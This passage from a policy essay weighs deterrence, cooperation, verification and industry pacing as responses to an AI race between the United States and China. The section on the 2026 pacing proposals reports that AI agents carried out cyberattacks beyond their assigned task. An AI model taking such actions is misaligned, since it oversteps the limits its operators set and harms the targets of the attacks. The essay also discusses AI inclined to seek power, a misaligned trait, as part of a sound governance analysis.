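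They add that peace between governments would not by itself make AI safe. Even if the United States and China could convincingly promise not to dominate each other, both might still rush to superintelligence for economic reasons.

### Deterrence, cooperation and trust

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is in no country's interest and consider deterrence and cooperation as alternatives. People who favour a race often assume that racing pays whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this overlooks the dangers of a race and the benefits of working together. Once they include these, a state's payoffs look like this:

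| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 5 | 0 |
| State races | 3 | 1 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Each state does best by holding back, provided the other does too. On these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will. Deterrence could make cooperation easier. If the threat of sabotage cut the reward for racing alone from 3 to 1, a state should hold back at any chance above one in five.

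Sabotage could also destroy the trust that cooperation needs. A state that saw a 40 percent chance of its rival holding back might lower that to 10 percent after a cyberattack, and would then race even for the smaller reward. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their payoffs matters, so these thresholds are illustrative.

Deterrence and cooperation might reinforce each other. Deterrence could provide more time for safety work, and cooperation could make better use of that time. If deterrence doubled the years available and cooperation doubled each year's progress on safety, total progress would quadruple. But hostility could undermine most cooperation.

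They call cooperation "robustly promising" and leave open whether states should pursue deterrence. They expect any delay to be temporary, because better algorithms and chips would eventually make large data centres unnecessary. They also worry that countries in a standoff would build AI to prevail over an enemy, which could make the AI more inclined to seek power. They admit that countries would train AI to favour their own interests anyway, so it is unclear how much danger a standoff would add.

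### Would fear of sabotage lead to an agreement?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states will not rush to adopt verification "without a strong cause", and that deterrence would provide one. A government that feared sabotage would open its projects to show they were harmless. The two sides would develop ways to check each other, and could then sign an agreement that each could enforce.

A frightened government might protect its projects instead of opening them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that large projects may become hard to hack, partly because AI systems could find and fix security weaknesses. Barnett and Scher ask whether rivals would eventually run out of ways to sabotage each other, as each side used up its methods and strengthened its defences. Fear would then push states towards openness only while their projects remained hard to protect.

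Openness helps a state with a harmless project, because rivals have less reason to attack what they understand. If most harmless projects let inspectors in, a refusal would look suspicious, and even reluctant states would feel pressure to do the same. This is probably the best argument for Hendrycks and Khoja's pathway. The argument is weaker if harmless projects also have secrets to protect, and a state close to a recursion would invite an attack by revealing its work. Abecassis's circularity objection also applies, since the rival has to know enough to make a credible threat before any inspector arrives.

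Even if governments want verification, inspectors cannot yet reliably tell what a large data centre is computing. Governments that were hacking each other would also struggle to develop the tools to do this together.

If states did reach an agreement, the cyber weapons they had built under MAIM could help enforce it. But a state has a reason to comply only if compliance protects it from attack. Sabotage is also useful in ordinary competition, so a government might keep damaging a rival's permitted projects and call it deterrence. Because a developer can mistake covert sabotage for a software fault, neither side could easily prove that it had stopped sabotaging the other. The agreement would therefore have to limit sabotage as well as AI development, and Hendrycks and Khoja do not explain how anyone would verify the limits on sabotage.

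There is little historical evidence that sabotage leads to cooperation. Barnett and Scher mention Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and cyberattacks on Iran's and North Korea's. Germany's programme ended with its defeat, and North Korea built the bomb. Iran accepted unusually thorough inspections in 2015, several years after the Stuxnet cyberattack, but sanctions relief was a large part of that deal, and the United States left it in 2018. In none of these cases could both sides do similar damage to each other's programmes.

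### From the hotline to the treaties of 1972

The Cold War is a more hopeful example, because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their main weapons within ten years of coming close to nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow could take hours to get through. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. The partial test ban followed in August, the NPT in 1968, and the ABM Treaty and a temporary freeze on missile launchers in May 1972.

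The United States and China agreed on their AI incident channel in September 2026. If they then moved at the same pace, they would reach comparable limits in 2035. That would be too late if recursion is only a few years away.

It is also doubtful that the hotline led to the treaties. The hotline required neither side to give up weapons or reveal secrets. Between the hotline and the treaties, the Soviet Union built enough missiles to catch up with the United States, so a freeze no longer meant accepting inferiority. China is still behind in AI, so it might have to catch up before it would accept a similar limit.

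Verification also developed in a different order from the one Hendrycks and Khoja expect. Belfield recalls that Soviet objections to on-site inspections had hindered arms control. The agreements of the early 1970s instead limited what the superpowers could already count, using satellites and other means that needed nobody's permission. Extensive on-site inspections of missiles came only with a treaty signed in 1987.

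An AI agreement could start the same way, with things visible from outside. Barnett and Scher suggest an early ban on putting data centres in bunkers or on submarines. Satellites could help check for excavation.

Two other differences make the AI case harder. Under MAIM, governments might have to negotiate while damaging each other's AI projects, whereas neither Cold War superpower had to keep attacking the other's missile programme to maintain deterrence. The treaties of 1972 also left both sides with thousands of nuclear weapons, so a small violation would not have changed much, but a single successful violation of an agreement on superintelligence might be decisive.

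### When an early step gets in the way

MAIM requires data centres that rival governments can penetrate but thieves cannot. Researchers at RAND have defined five levels of security for AI models. At the third, a company can probably stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, while the fourth and fifth are meant to defend against powerful states. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend enough security to stop well-financed terrorists, but not the best efforts of the most capable governments. That would put companies at about the third level. Belfield wrote in 2024 that none had reached it.

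The difference is less clear in a real computer network than in theory, because a criminal can find the same software flaw that a spy agency uses. A theft would also make later cooperation less useful, because an agreement between Washington and Beijing would control less of the danger once a dangerous model had spread to people outside any treaty.

A weak agency could hinder fuller cooperation by looking like a solution. Governments might point to its certificates as a reason to do nothing more, and companies that had met its standards would have an argument against stricter ones. Belfield expects the opposite, and the IAEA's safeguards did become much stronger. But an important part of that change came only after inspectors learned what Iraq had hidden from them. With superintelligence, there might be no chance to learn from such a failure.

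### The pacing proposals of 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's head wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow improvements in capability so that work on safety can keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he changed his mind because AI had begun to help build its successors and OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that went beyond their task. He thought "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it for alignment.

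Anthropic's CEO proposed three steps, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access so that they could examine training as well as finished models and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of unchecked progress, with government support where the law made this difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek to coordinate with authoritarian ones, which he acknowledged would be much harder.

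Anthropic immediately gave outside evaluators permanent access (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*), and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk replied that "Dario is right". Neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition is dangerous but asks whether the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. His objection is strongest against evaluators who can report a problem but cannot stop a company. Amodei (2026) also wants laws, and in November he set out principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

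China poses a further difficulty for the plan. Amodei says a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports restricting the chips it can buy. But if China is only about six months behind, American companies could not slow down by a year or two and stay ahead unless China slowed down too. Either chip controls would have to hold China back, or the hardest of his three steps would have to succeed early.

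Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That might reduce misuse, but it would do little to reassure a rival government, because foreign officials would see less of what American companies could do and have more reason to suspect that the hidden capabilities were dangerous.

Some measures would be useful whichever strategy governments chose:

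| Measure | MAIM | Agency | Halt treaty | National lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators in companies | Helps if rivals believe the results | Gives future inspectors experience | Shows how close a recursion is | May catch a dangerous failure |
| Research on verification | Makes red lines easier to monitor | Makes inspections possible | Makes inspections possible | Could help check China's promises |
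| Tracking new AI chips | Shows where large projects could be | Supports limits on chip sales | Makes hidden clusters harder to build | Helps enforce export controls |
| Security against criminals | Keeps models from terrorists | Supports safety standards | Keeps old models from spreading | Protects American technology |
| Ban on data centres in bunkers | Keeps projects vulnerable | Makes sites easier to find | Makes sites easier to find | Leaves American projects exposed |
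| Slower progress in democracies | May reassure rivals | Creates common limits | Does not stop development | Could use up the lead |

The first four proposals have some value under every position, while a national-lead strategy gives reasons to reject the last two. Chip tracking is the most urgent, because chips that disappear before tracking starts are hard to find later. Agreement in principle could also break down over chip tracking, because Washington would like to know where China's chips are, but its present policy gives it little reason to tell Beijing where its own are.
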